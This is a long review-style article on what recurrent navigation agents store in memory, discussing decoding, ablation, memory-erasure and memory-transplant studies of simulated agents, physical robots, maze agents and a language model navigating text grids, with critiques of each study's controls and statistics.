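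The type of decoder may have contributed to this puzzle. A decision tree only checks whether a value is above or below a threshold, so a unit that varies by a ten-thousandth can be as useful to it as one that varies by 1. The agent chooses its actions from a weighted sum of its GRU units, in which such a small variation would normally have no effect. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) uses a decoder that is less prone to this problem. It uses ridge regression, a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights, to predict an agent's past and future positions from 512 memory values. Unless the researchers rescale the units first, the penalty discourages the enormous weight that a nearly constant unit would need to contribute. Separate decoders for coordinates fixed to the starting point and coordinates relative to the agent's body also test which frame the memory uses.

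The decoder failed to recover collisions from the sighted agent's memory, whereas collisions were decoded from the blind agent's memory with 98% accuracy. A sighted agent can usually steer around an obstacle before touching it, so it has less use for a record of collisions. This fits the conjecture that networks learn only what they have to work out, given the senses they have. However, the experiments differed in many other ways, including the decoder and the amount of data. Wijmans and colleagues trained the blind agent's decoder on a million samples, about 36 times as many as were used for the sighted agent.

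### Removing units

Dwivedi and colleagues also followed the object-finding agent through training. As it improved, visible targets, visited places and free space became easier to decode. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar pattern in how individual units encode location in agents learning a task with shortcuts. The units' responses became more consistent from place to place early in training, while the agents were learning to navigate, but not after that. These parallels between representation and performance suggest that the agents need this information, and ablation can test whether they do.

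The object-finding agent depended heavily on a few units that tracked whether the target was visible. Removing ten of them reduced its SPL far more than removing 50 random units did, and removing more of them also reduced its success rate. The agent presumably walked past objects it would otherwise have recognised. Removing units that tracked free space ahead lowered SPL less but raised the success rate. Dwivedi and colleagues think this may be because the agent explored more.

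The ablations for the point-goal agent used the version with the small vision network, which normally succeeded in 87.8% of episodes. Removing 50 random units or 50 units for nearby free space had almost no effect. But removing the 50 units that ranked highest for distance from the start cut success almost to zero, and episodes ran to the 500-step limit.

Six of those 50 units also ranked among the top 50 for distance to the goal, and removing just these six caused a drastic drop. As expected, the agent needed to know how far away its goal was, but the experiment provides no separate evidence that it used its distance from the start.

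Removing the free-space units did no harm, but this result is harder to interpret because they made up only a tenth of the GRU and other units may carry the same information. Dwivedi and colleagues also removed units that had not ranked as relevant to any fact the agent had learned. Losing a quarter of them lowered the point-goal agent's SPL from 0.714 to 0.659, and losing half lowered it to 0.314, with success down to 57.8%. Those units must have carried other important information or contributed in small amounts to the facts the agent had learned. A low SHAP value therefore doesn't mean that the agent can do without a unit.

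### How much the point-goal agent relies on its camera

Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that point-goal agents rely less on vision than object-finding agents do. This is plausible, because a goal sensor provides the direction to walk in and the moment to stop, so the agent needs its camera only to deal with obstacles. An agent without such a sensor has to get all of this from images. Monaci and colleagues studied that problem in agents whose goal is a photograph. They froze each agent's vision network and trained a decoder to compare the current view with the goal photograph, which a point-goal agent never needs to learn to do. The decoder predicted the distance and direction between the two viewpoints and how much the images overlap.

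The evidence from iSEE is indirect. Dwivedi and colleagues blanked the images while forcing the agent along human paths, to see what a decoder could read. They do not report letting the agent navigate on its own with blank images, which would have directly measured how often it reaches its goal without sight. The ablations don't replace that test, because an agent could lose its 50 main free-space units and still avoid obstacles using the rest.

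The setting also made vision and memory less important than they would be in a whole building. The agents worked in single rooms, where walking towards the goal and stepping around furniture is often enough. There are no corridors to choose between and few dead ends to remember. An agent that had to cross several rooms might depend much more on its camera, and might also have some use for a map. The point-goal agent also had much less training than the agents in the Habitat experiments. Dwivedi and colleagues analysed it after about 50 million steps, compared with billions for the blind agent and the DD-PPO agent.

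## Agents on real robots

In most of the simulated experiments, the agent moves exactly as commanded unless something blocks it, and its position readings have no error. A physical robot takes time to speed up and brake, its wheels slip, and its position estimates contain errors. Its memory may therefore need to track things that a simulated agent's memory doesn't, such as the robot's speed. Someone also has to supervise every real episode, so samples are far smaller than in simulation.

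Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed analysis of such an agent's internals in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*. They trained a point-goal agent in simulation, ran it for 262 episodes on a physical robot, and examined what its memory held and what happened when they erased that memory.

### The robot and its inputs

The agent receives a colour image from a front camera, a range scan, its previous action and two estimates of its position and heading, according to *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation* (Park, Racca and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that builds on the same agent. It also receives the goal as fixed coordinates relative to the start. The robot uses four depth cameras facing different ways to compute the scan, which gives the distance to the nearest obstacle in every direction.

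Small networks encode these inputs, and a two-layer GRU combines them into the recurrent memory. One linear layer turns the memory into probabilities for 28 actions, each pairing one of four forward speeds with one of seven turning speeds. Another linear layer estimates future reward. Observations can affect the robot's movements only through the GRU, which matters for the erasure experiments below.

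NAVER LABS Europe, the company laboratory behind the study, used recordings of the real robot to model how it accelerates, brakes and turns, and added this model to the simulator. The laboratory's research page, *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation*, reports a resulting speed of 0.7 metres per second, with no stops between decisions.

The agent succeeded in 92.5% of episodes on the real robot. The smallest sample that gives exactly this figure is 37 successes in 40 episodes, so the margin of error is probably several percentage points either way. The result is still impressive for an agent trained without any real sensor readings.

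### Range scans matter more than colour images

Janny and colleagues used Shapley values to rank the agent's inputs, the way iSEE ranked memory units. Odometry (the robot's running estimate of its own movement) and the range scan mattered most, and the colour image mattered little. The laboratory, NAVER LABS Europe, states this more strongly in *Out of the box robot navigation and spatial AI*, reporting that the agent ignores the colour camera completely.

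The likely reason is that the scan directly gives the distances the agent needs, whereas a network has to work them out from a colour image. During training, the agent therefore didn't need to learn to estimate distances from images.

The agent's reliance on scans rather than its camera turned out to be lucky, because simulated colour images look noticeably different from real ones, while simulated and real scans are almost impossible to tell apart. When the laboratory added training signals that forced the agent to use its camera, it still navigated very well in simulation, but its success rate on the real robot dropped to zero. After a few steps it repeated the same behaviour indefinitely.

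The camera's low ranking applies only to this set of sensors. An agent without the scan would have to find obstacles some other way, and the colour image might then rank high. The ranking is also weak evidence about whether the task requires sight, because the scan is a form of sight.

Some of the same researchers had earlier studied when a robot uses its cameras. In *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021) ran simulator-trained agents on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled research robot, in a furnished French castle and a modern office. The agents had a GRU and received colour and depth images and the distance and direction of the goal. The best agent, trained first on 72 scanned Gibson buildings and then on a scan of the test building, reached 10 of 11 goals in the castle and all 10 in the office.

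An agent trained only on the Gibson buildings reached all 11 goals in the real castle but only 5 of 10 in the real office. In the simulated castle it reached 8 of 11. The real castle was probably not easier than the simulated one, so the difference between those two results mostly shows how much results can vary with so few episodes.

To see what the network responded to, Sadek and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that calculates how strongly the score of the chosen action depends on each region of the image. Let Aₖ be the grid of values that the last image-processing layer produces for its k-th visual feature, and y the score of the action taken. Then

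heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ), where αₖ is the average of ∂y/∂Aₖ over the grid

A region is "hot" if its features would raise the score of that action. The researchers also added up the gradients to estimate how much the images mattered at each step.

Researchers placed cardboard boxes across the robot's path. The agent relied more on the depth image as the robot approached the boxes, most when they blocked its way completely, and less as it drove around them. In a control episode, the same boxes stood in view but out of the way, and the depth image mattered much less, except at one moment when the robot was nearly blocked. On an L-shaped route, the agent barely used depth while driving straight, then used it heavily when it had to find the turn. Images did not influence the decision to stop, which the agent can base on its distance from the goal. The influence of the goal reading stayed roughly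 constant throughout.

The control with the boxes shows that the network wasn't just reacting to conspicuous objects. But the evidence comes from a handful of episodes, and a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the input, not the effect of removing it. An image could be essential and still have a small gradient at a given moment.

### Whose map is it?

NAVER LABS Europe wants robots that work in a new building without an earlier scan or an external positioning system. The position readings make it hard to judge how close the agent comes to this goal.

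Park and colleagues describe the agent's two position estimates as odometry-based and mapping-based. Odometry errors accumulate because the error from each wheel slip stays in the estimate. Mapping-based localisation limits these errors by comparing sensor readings with a stored map to work out where the robot is. The software may load a map made earlier or build one as the robot drives. Either way, the system contains a map, but the network never receives it.

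Sadek and colleagues' robot had a floor plan of the building before it moved, because its positioning software used a map exported from the simulator. The network received only the distance and direction of the goal, but the accuracy of those two numbers depended on the floor plan.

The network can therefore fairly be called "map-free", but the term is doubtful for the robot as a whole. The decoding experiments still stand, because a position reading contains no walls, and any walls in the agent's memory must come from its own sensors or from what it learned about buildings in training. However, the robot's use of a mapping-based position estimate weakens the claim that learned navigation makes mapping software unnecessary. Since odometry is among the most important inputs, the agent may manage well without that estimate, at least on short routes. Driving the same routes with the estimate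 switched off would show how much of the 92.5% depends on it.

### Predict, then correct

A moving robot has to choose a command before it knows the full effect of the previous one. At 0.7 metres per second, a robot with a half-second delay between sensing and moving travels 35 centimetres during that delay, which is enough to hit a door frame.

Engineers usually handle this with a Kalman filter, which estimates a quantity such as position in two steps:

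prediction = last estimate + expected movement

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the reading can move the estimate. In the simplest case,

K = variance of prediction / (variance of prediction + variance of reading)

Suppose the last estimate put the robot 2 metres down a corridor, and the robot has since driven at 0.7 metres per second for one second. The predicted position is then 2.70 metres. If the prediction is typically wrong by 20 centimetres and the sensor by 10, the variances are 0.04 and 0.01, and K is 0.8. A reading of 2.50 metres gives a new estimate of 2.70 − 0.8 × 0.20 = 2.54 metres. With a worse sensor, K would be smaller and the estimate would stay closer to the prediction.

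Janny and colleagues argue that their agent learned to predict where the robot will be from its last action, then correct the error using its sensors. Nobody trained it to predict positions, but it learned to because the simulated robot had inertia, and an agent that ignored this would have driven into things.

A GRU is well suited to this kind of calculation. Its update can be written as

h_t = h_(t−1) + z × (c − h_(t−1))

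where c is a candidate memory computed from the new observation and the old memory, and z is a learned gate between 0 and 1. This has the same form as the correction step, with z in the role of K. The resemblance doesn't make every GRU a Kalman filter, because nothing forces z to depend on how reliable the sensors are, and training has to supply the prediction step.

Some behavioural evidence also suggests that the agent relies on expectations about its own motion. The robot has a safety program that overrides the network to slow or stop the robot near obstacles. Agents trained without this program hesitated at doors, made several attempts and sometimes turned back. After the laboratory added the program to the simulator and retrained the agents, the robot went through doors much more smoothly. Similarly, Sadek and colleagues found in 2021 that adding noise to a simulated robot's cameras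 hardly changed its performance, but adding noise to its movements could reduce its performance as much as the move to the real building did.

The door example could reflect a learned model of motion, or only a habit of approaching doors more slowly. Decoding shows more directly what the agent anticipates.

### How far ahead the memory looks

Janny and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the robot's future position from its memory. A linear decoder, which uses only weighted sums of the memory values, was wrong by 0.77 metres on average. When the decoder also received the goal and the previous action, the error fell to 0.44 metres.

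The 43% improvement comes from information outside the memory, so it is not evidence about the memory. The decoder was also given the "previous" action, which the agent took after the researchers recorded the memory. The memory determines only the probability of each action, and the program then draws one at random, so the memory could not contain the result of the draw. The 0.77 metres is the better measure of what can be decoded from the memory alone.

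How good 0.77 metres is depends on how predictable the robot's motion is. The robot covers that distance in 1.1 seconds, and its inertia prevents it from changing course abruptly. A decoder could do reasonably well by assuming that the robot keeps its present speed and heading, both of which follow from the latest readings. Janny and colleagues report no control with an untrained network for this test.

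They describe the result as evidence of fairly precise plans over a limited horizon, and they did not find sound plans at longer range. The blind agent's memory was no more informative at long range. "Plan" may be too strong a word for either agent, since predicting the robot's own motion would be enough to forecast the next metre or so. Evidence for a plan would have to come from a place where two routes are open and the robot's current motion favours neither. If a decoder could predict from the memory which route the robot would take there, the memory would contain a choice of route and not just the robot's current motion.

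### A map of the next few metres

The researchers also decoded an occupancy map of the 3 by 3 metres around the robot from the memory, both in simulation and on the physical robot. This is the closest thing to the blind agent's floor plans that anyone has decoded from a real robot trained end to end, though the area is far smaller than a building. NAVER LABS Europe cautiously writes that the memory "holds elements of emerging maps".

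The range scan covers all directions, and if the robot is at the centre of the map, the edges are only 1.5 metres away. Much of the map can therefore come from the latest scan, which enters the GRU at every step. An untrained GRU would also retain some of this information, as the experiments with iSEE showed for nearby free space. Without a comparison to an untrained GRU, the result shows that information about nearby obstacles reaches the memory, but not that the agent stores the layout of places it has left.

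As with the depth-camera agent in simulation, a better test would score only places outside the current view, such as those behind an open door or around a corner. A larger map would also help.

### Erasing the memory

To test whether the agent uses what it stores, Janny and colleagues reset the recurrent memory at fixed intervals while the robot was driving:

| Memory erased | Distance driven between erasures, at 0.7 m/s | Success rate | Successes if there were 20 episodes |
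|---|---|---|---|
| Never (default) | – | 100% | 20 |
| Every 30 seconds | 21 m | 85% | 17 |
| Every 10 seconds | 7 m | 80% | 16 |
| Every 3 seconds | 2.1 m | 75% | 15 |

The number of episodes behind each row is unclear. The paper's caption gives 14, which fits the study's total of 262 episodes (four sets of 20 and thirteen sets of 14). But 14 episodes can't give a success rate of 75% or 80%, since 10 successes would be 71%, 11 would be 79% and 12 would be 86%. All the percentages are possible with 20 episodes, so either the caption is wrong or the researchers calculated the percentages in some other way.

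The differences are small, even with 20 episodes. The agent completed 17 when its memory was erased every 30 seconds and 15 when it was erased every 3 seconds. The default score of 100% is probably also a little lucky, because the agent's success rate elsewhere in the study is 92.5%. An agent with that true success rate would complete all 20 episodes about one time in five. It would also complete 17 or fewer about one time in five, so the score of 17 could be due to chance. It would complete 15 or fewer only about 1.4% of the time. The results are decent evidence that erasing the memory every 3 seconds does harm, but little evidence about the longer intervals.

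The robot reaches three-quarters of its goals even when its memory is erased every 3 seconds. At that rate, the memory is on average only a second and a half old. The blind agent, by contrast, benefited from observations hundreds of steps old. The methods differ, since the blind agent always kept its latest observations, but the contrast makes sense because the robot's next scan after an erasure shows the nearest obstacles again.

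Lost information may not explain all the failures. The robot's memory is normally empty when it is standing still at the start of an episode, but here the robot was moving, so the sudden change may have disturbed its control. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, found that disturbing a recurrent memory can have lasting effects. In their simulations of an unmanned aircraft, an outside supervisor sometimes took over the steering temporarily. Afterwards, facts about the task were harder to decode from the LSTM's memory, and the aircraft collided more often. They suggest a feedback loop in which a disturbed memory changes the aircraft's actions and therefore its observations, which disturb the memory further.

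It is also hard to explain why success dropped to 40% (8 of 20 episodes) when the researchers never refreshed the memory near the goal. The drop is far too large to be chance. If "refreshed" means erased, the agent did worst when the researchers stopped erasing its memory near the goal, even though it does best when they never erase it. If it means updated with new observations, the robot would have had to keep drawing its commands from a single distribution, because observations reach its motors only through the GRU, and it is surprising that it would still stop correctly in 40% of episodes.

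Perhaps an erasure on the way sometimes puts the memory into an abnormal state, and the next erasure clears it. The laboratory saw an agent get stuck in such a state when it had to use its colour camera. Recordings of the failed episodes would be a better guide than this guess. Until someone explains the 40%, the erasure results can't be taken to show that success simply rises with memory.

### The blocked door

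The agent's value estimate, its prediction of future reward, is another way to see what the agent anticipates over longer distances. A linear layer computes this estimate from the memory, so the layer is in effect a decoder trained along with the agent. NAVER LABS Europe describes a demonstration episode in which the value estimate changed a lot.

The robot had two routes to the goal and chose the slightly longer one, through a door that turned out to be blocked by people. It turned south to look for another way, and the value estimate dropped. It then tried to get around the obstruction to the north, but glass panels stood in the way, and the estimate became negative. When the robot turned back, the estimate jumped, although the goal was still far away. The robot returned to the blocked door, took the other door instead and reached the goal. By then the estimate had settled at 2.5, the reward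 for a successful stop.

The laboratory takes this as some evidence that the agent keeps track of whole routes, not only the effect of its next action. The estimate jumped before the robot had made any progress, which supports that reading. But once the robot has turned to face an open corridor back towards the goal, the agent can predict several metres of rewarded progress from its current scan and position alone. This is also a single episode that the laboratory picked out afterwards.

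Park and colleagues concluded that the agent's value estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar situations, which is another reason for caution. They trained a version of the agent among simulated crowds and tested it with crowds that behaved differently. In these tests they kept an external store of past situations, each labelled good or bad. Collisions with people averaged 4.00 when the value estimate supplied the labels and 3.24 when the labels came from what had actually happened. A door full of people may have been an unfamiliar situation for the original agent.

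The robot's behaviour at the end is perhaps better evidence than the value estimate. It returned to where it had chosen the first door and chose the other one. Either it remembered that the first door was blocked or its scan showed the people still standing there. Erasing its memory just before the second choice would distinguish these explanations, at least if the people had moved out of the sensors' view. A robot that depended on memory would then probably try the blocked door again.

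### Robot studies from 2026

The clearest recent example of a layout decoded on a real robot is in *Remember Where You Walk*, in which Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 to explore mazes without any goal. Its memory is a grid of 50 by 50 cells, aligned with the maze. At each step the network can change only the cells within about half a metre of the robot, so whatever it wrote elsewhere stays intact. They compared this memory with an LSTM and several other standard designs, and trained all of these designs to predict the maze's walls as well as to explore.

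In 100 new simulated mazes, the designs covered between 65% and 83% of the maze, which the researchers regard as comparable. Only the grid memory came to contain the layout. Its error in predicting walls fell from 0.33 to 0.1 during an episode, while the others' error hardly fell. The LSTM agent explored reactively, forgot where it had been and sometimes walked in circles around a wall.

An agent can succeed without building a map. The LSTM agent did about as well without one, even though part of its training rewarded it for storing the walls. Magnus and colleagues point out that their mazes are small enough for reactive strategies to work.

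The LSTM may have failed to keep such a map because it was trained on short sequences, rather than because LSTMs can't hold one. The robot acts 50 times a second, and each training batch contained 20 consecutive steps from each simulated robot, or 0.4 seconds. If the training signal reached back no further than that, the LSTM had little chance to learn to remember a wall for most of a 70-second episode. The blind agent trained on sequences of 256 steps, and each step was much longer. The grid memory avoids this problem because its designers built persistence into it.

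Magnus and colleagues also ran the grid-memory robot in a real outdoor maze of 5 by 5 metres, and its error in predicting walls fell sharply within 30 seconds. However, its wall readings were simulated. A camera about eight metres above the ground tracked the robot, and software calculated the readings from its position and a stored map of the walls, which the researchers had measured beforehand. The run shows that the memory works on a real robot with imperfect motion.

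*See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) reports decoding occupancy from a navigation model in real-world runs, with tests on a Go2 and a humanoid robot. The decoder uses the model's predictions of what lies ahead rather than a recurrent memory, so the result is more relevant to anticipation than to memory.

Other work has improved on erasure as a test by swapping memories instead. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) argues that a change in a robot's next action after someone alters its memory does not prove that the memory guides its behaviour, since any disturbance can change an action. The researchers replaced a robot policy's stored history with one from an episode that had the opposite target, while keeping the current input the same. Every policy they tested then failed in all 48 runs, each time going for the target in the transplanted history. Such a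 specific error is much harder to attribute to a general disturbance than a drop in performance, which is all that erasure can produce.

The same swap could be tried on the robot at the blocked door. The experimenters could record its memory in one episode with the left door blocked and in another with the right door blocked, then exchange the two memories when the robot is back at the junction and both doors are out of sensor range. If it then headed for the door that was actually blocked, it would have to be storing and using a small part of the building's layout, namely which door is blocked.

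## Agents in mazes and open fields

Swapping memories between episodes is easier in a small grid maze, where a program can set every number in the memory directly, than on a physical robot. Li and Liu (2025) did something similar in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, using an agent that walks through the same maze repeatedly.

### A maze learned by repetition

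The maze has 10 by 10 cells, and each cell has a 30% chance of containing an obstacle. The agent sees only the 3 by 3 block of cells around it and can move up, down, left or right. It has no sensor for position and heading and isn't given the goal's coordinates, so it has to search on its first attempt. When it reaches the goal, the program puts it back at the start but doesn't reset its recurrent memory, a GRU with 128 numbers.

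Li and Liu trained the network with an evolutionary method. In each generation they made 100,000 copies with slightly altered weights, ran them all in 200 new mazes, and ranked the copies by the length of their last successful path. They then shifted the weights towards those of the best copies. After about 8,000 generations, the agent was good at finding short routes. In 10,000 mazes it had never seen, it reached 96% of its goals, and its last path had an optimality of 0.92. If optimality means shortest path divided by path taken, as in SPL, that path was about 9% longer than the shortest one.

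The 0.92 describes a route the agent has practised, so it should not be compared with the SPL of an agent on its first visit to a building. The agent improves over attempts while its weights and the maze stay the same, so it must be using its own memory to take a shorter route. Wijmans and colleagues did not test whether the blind agent could do this. But Li and Liu's training method selected for that ability, whereas nothing in the blind agent's training rewarded a second walk.

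### Comparing memory with the shape of a path

Li and Liu compared the agent's memory with its paths to find out what the memory holds. They turned each path into an image of 21 by 21 pixels (441 values) that is brightest on the path and fades with distance from it, so that similar paths give similar images.

They related these to the 128 memory values by canonical correlation analysis. The method looks for a weighted sum of the memory values and a weighted sum of the pixels that rise and fall together as closely as possible:

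ρ = max over u and v of correlation(u · h, v · b)

Here h is the memory, b is the image, and u and v are the two sets of weights. The method then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each pair is called a mode.

Canonical correlation can find more than a comparison of single units. Suppose a path is described by how far it goes east (x) and north (y), which vary independently and by equal amounts, and the memory has two units with values x + y and x − y. Either unit alone has a correlation of only 0.71 with x. But the sum of the units is 2x and their difference is 2y, so together they contain both distances in full, and canonical correlation finds two modes with a correlation of 1.

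Li and Liu recorded the views along a good route and fed this sequence to the network repeatedly until the memory settled into a cycle. They took their memory samples from these cycles rather than from ordinary walks, keeping the cycles in which the network chose the same moves as on the original route. In these samples, each of the first ten modes had a correlation above 0.8.

In canonical correlation analysis, the weights are chosen to make the correlations high, so some correlation appears even in noise. In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between brain scans and symptoms fell to about zero on data left out of the fitting. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* examined 100 published analyses of brain and behaviour and found that the number of samples per feature alone predicted most of the variation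 in the reported correlations (R² = 0.83).

Li and Liu's workflow shows 4,000 samples for 128 + 441 = 569 features, or about seven per feature. For pure noise in these proportions, random-matrix theory predicts a highest correlation of about 0.5, provided the samples are independent. Chance may therefore have inflated the ten correlations, but it is unlikely to have produced them. Testing the fitted weights on new paths would show whether the correlations are inflated. Li and Liu instead describe repeating the whole analysis on other mazes, which refits the weights and can overfit each time.

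Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, followed this up with larger samples of 10,000 to 20,000 paths, and added video games, a second training method and Mamba, a newer kind of recurrent network. All ten modes stayed above 0.7. Separately, they compared the distance between each pair of paths with the distance between the corresponding memories. The correlation was 0.95 for a Mamba agent in mazes, and 0.85 and 0.75 for two agents in a game. This comparison fits no weights, so it can't overfit in the same way, and it is much more convincing evidence that the memories really correspond to the paths.

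Li and Liu's random-network control is weaker than their description suggests. They write that random networks gave correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2, but their plot shows strong correlations in the first few modes. In the control described in the follow-up, the researchers drew random memory values for every step of a path and adjusted them until the output layer would choose the right move. The correlations collapsed after three modes, so choosing the right moves isn't enough to produce ten correlated modes.

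But those random values never depended on what the agent saw, whereas the trained network had repeatedly received the views along the route. Because those views depend on the path, even an untrained GRU that received them might show some correspondence, but neither paper reports that control.

Because the images contain only the path, even a perfect correlation couldn't show whether the memory holds obstacles the agent saw elsewhere in the maze. Li and Liu conclude that the network encodes direction, distance and obstacle layout. The evidence fits direction and distance well, but a network that remembered one good route through each maze and forgot every side passage could produce the same correlations.

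### Transplanting part of a memory

Both papers then tested whether the agent uses the part of its memory that corresponds to the path. They took the memory of an agent that had settled on a good route and separated the dimensions with the highest canonical correlations (typically five to ten in Li and Liu's paper) from the rest. They then gave the agent this memory at the start of an episode, either intact or with part of it replaced by random values, and measured how long the agent took to settle on a route.

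| Memory at the start | Typical time to settle |
|---|---|
| Empty | about 250 steps |
| Whole memory from a good route | about 50 steps |
| High-correlation dimensions kept, the others random | about 50 steps |
| High-correlation dimensions random, the others kept | about 250 steps |

The most important result, in the last row, is that overwriting those few dimensions made the agent take as long as if it had never been in the maze.

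Li and Liu write in their introduction that the perturbation doubles path length and halves success. In their results section, they report only settling times for this test, so the claims about path length and success are hard to assess. The settling times show only that the agent lost the benefit of a transplanted memory, not that it lost its ability to navigate.

The third row suggests that overwriting any other five to ten dimensions would not have done as much harm, since the researchers randomised many more there and the agent lost nothing. However, the number of dimensions is a poor measure of the size of a disturbance. Some dimensions vary a lot from path to path and others hardly at all, so random values in a highly variable dimension push the memory much further from its usual state. The dimensions that match the path best may also be the most variable.

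These experiments lack a control that overwrites a random set of dimensions and moves the memory as far as the original interventions do. Li and Liu mention that they sometimes applied the same interventions to low-correlation dimensions, but they give no numbers. Li and colleagues report no such random set.

Li and colleagues added random noise to the whole memory of agents that had settled on a route. They measured whether the memory returned to its usual cycle, but not how the noise affected the path. The memory generally returned to that cycle quickly, though it took much longer in two games with many moving opponents or prey.

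The speed of recovery depends on a number called the Lyapunov exponent, λ. A small disturbance of size δ₀ changes over t steps roughly as

δ_t = δ₀ × e^(λt)

so it dies out if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. In one of Li and Liu's measurements, λ peaked at about −0.004 for the trained network and +0.028 for a random one. At those rates a disturbance halves every 170 steps or so in the trained network and doubles every 25 in the random one. Elsewhere they give −0.1 to −0.4 for mature cycles, which would halve it within seven steps. Either way, a memory that corrects small errors on each lap can hold on to a route for a long time.

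The transplants show that the agent uses this part of its memory, but it could be storing only a route there. The tests that would distinguish a route from a layout in the blind agent would also work here. For example, researchers could block a corridor on the practised route or start the agent in a side passage it had once explored. Neither paper reports such a test.

### Foraging in an open field

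An agent that has to keep itself fed has more reason to remember many places. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* puts one in a new arena of 96 by 96 cells each episode, with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid. The agent sees a window of 9 by 11 cells around itself. It earns 0.5 per step while its health, food, drink and energy are all above half, and loses 0.2 for each one that falls below half. The reward has no term for location, and the agent has no position sensor. Its recurrent memory is a GRU with 512 units, trained for 3 billion steps.

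The trained agent first walks in widening loops around its starting point, and later returns directly to food patches well outside its view. Agents without a recurrent memory get stuck in small loops and die much sooner.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to 7,978 decisions about which patch to revisit. The best predictors were how recently the agent had visited a patch and how many cows it had seen there. The cow count suggests that the agent remembers what was where. Recency is harder to interpret, because the model did not include distance, and a patch the agent has just left is usually close by. An ant with path integration and a few stored vectors could also return directly to a patch.

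Decoders could use the agent's memory to estimate its position relative to its starting point, at times up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. They did better as training went on. Decoders for position relative to the agent's own body stayed at chance.

This looks like a map-like coordinate system that emerged from the struggle to survive, but the researchers had trained the agent to have one. Besides earning rewards, the network had to output its current position relative to the start, and training penalised the error:

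L = average of ‖p̂ − p‖²

where p̂ is the network's answer and p is the true position. When the researchers removed this extra objective, decoding fell to chance. Reinforcement learning alone had not produced a position that these decoders could read.

Agents trained without the objective scored lower in large arenas but not in small ones, and they moved in much the same way as agents trained with it. Storing position in a form that a weighted sum can recover therefore seems to help over long distances, but agents can do much of their foraging without it. They may navigate by simpler means, or they may store position in some other form.

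The extra objective also helps explain why only one coordinate system was readable, since the network had to output its position relative to the start and never relative to its body. The arena's orientation also never changes, which makes fixed coordinates convenient.

Decoding positions 50 to 100 steps away is weaker evidence of long memory and planning than it appears. The network had learned to report the agent's current position, which is a clue to past positions, as with the blind agent. In a walled arena, it is also a clue to future positions, since an agent near the eastern edge can't go much further east. The study's chance level, which comes from the average distance the agent moves, doesn't rule out that the decoders relied only on the current position. There is some sign of additional information, because the decoders for past and future positions used increasingly different units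 as the interval grew.

The agents in buildings got their position from a sensor at every step. If a position code does not arise on its own even when an agent has to find its way back to food, then the past positions decoded from the blind agent may depend heavily on its sensor. Some networks trained specifically to track their own position developed grid-like units.

### A language model that is shown the whole grid

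Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a map in a very different agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights can be downloaded. At each step the model receives the entire grid as text, with each cell shown as a symbol for wall, open floor, the goal or the agent. It reasons in writing and then chooses one of four moves. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from open floor to dense mazes.

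The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. They gave a decoder this activity and the coordinates of one cell, and the decoder predicted what was in the cell. Repeating this for every cell produces a complete map. A non-linear decoder with one hidden layer was right about 70% of the time overall and 75.7% of the time on 11 by 11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear decoder on those grids.

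Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes its surroundings non-linearly. The design of the linear decoder makes this inference doubtful. Its score for each type of cell c, such as "wall", has the form

score_c = w_c · a + u_c x + v_c y + b_c

where a is the model's activity, x and y are the cell's coordinates, and the other letters are weights fixed by training. The activity is the same for every cell of a given grid, so the first term is too. Only the coordinates distinguish one cell from another, and they enter with the same weights in every grid. The decoder can therefore do no more than divide a grid into a few regions with straight borders. It would fail to draw a maze even if the model's activity contained a perfect linear map. A separate linear decoder for each cell would have been a fair test.

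The 70% figure also needs a baseline. In the published examples, the outer ring of cells is always wall, and on an 11 by 11 grid that ring makes up 40 of the 121 cells. The non-linear decoder could learn this from the coordinates alone. Arghal and colleagues do not report results for a decoder that received only coordinates.

The evidence is better for the locations of the agent and the goal, which matter most to the task. The decoder's best guesses for these were on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids, where two random cells would be almost nine steps apart. The decoder recovered walls poorly, so the decoded map mainly shows roughly where the agent is and where it has to go.

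Accuracy dropped from 75% to 60% when the researchers instead used activity from after the model's reasoning, but accuracy in decoding the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5% with the best decoder. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activity from representing the surroundings towards representing the choice of action, which fits both changes.

They also tested whether the model acts on the decoded map. About 87% of its moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with an average of 82.5% on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded one, so errors in the model's own map could explain some of its mistakes. But of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size, so the decoded map is evidently missing information that the model uses.

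A transplant experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the model's activity with its activity on a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing it in a single layer changed none of 456 moves. Replacing it in all layers at once always changed the move, but doing that to the activity for the grid's text amounts to showing the model a different grid.

A language model relies less on a stored map because the grid remains in its prompt. The blind agent can recall a wall it hit 200 steps ago only from its recurrent memory. A language model can look back at the symbol for any wall through attention, which connects each new word to the earlier text. If walls are hard to decode from the last few words of the prompt, the model may be reading them from the grid instead. Its decoded map is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent that has to discover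 a building would form a map of it.

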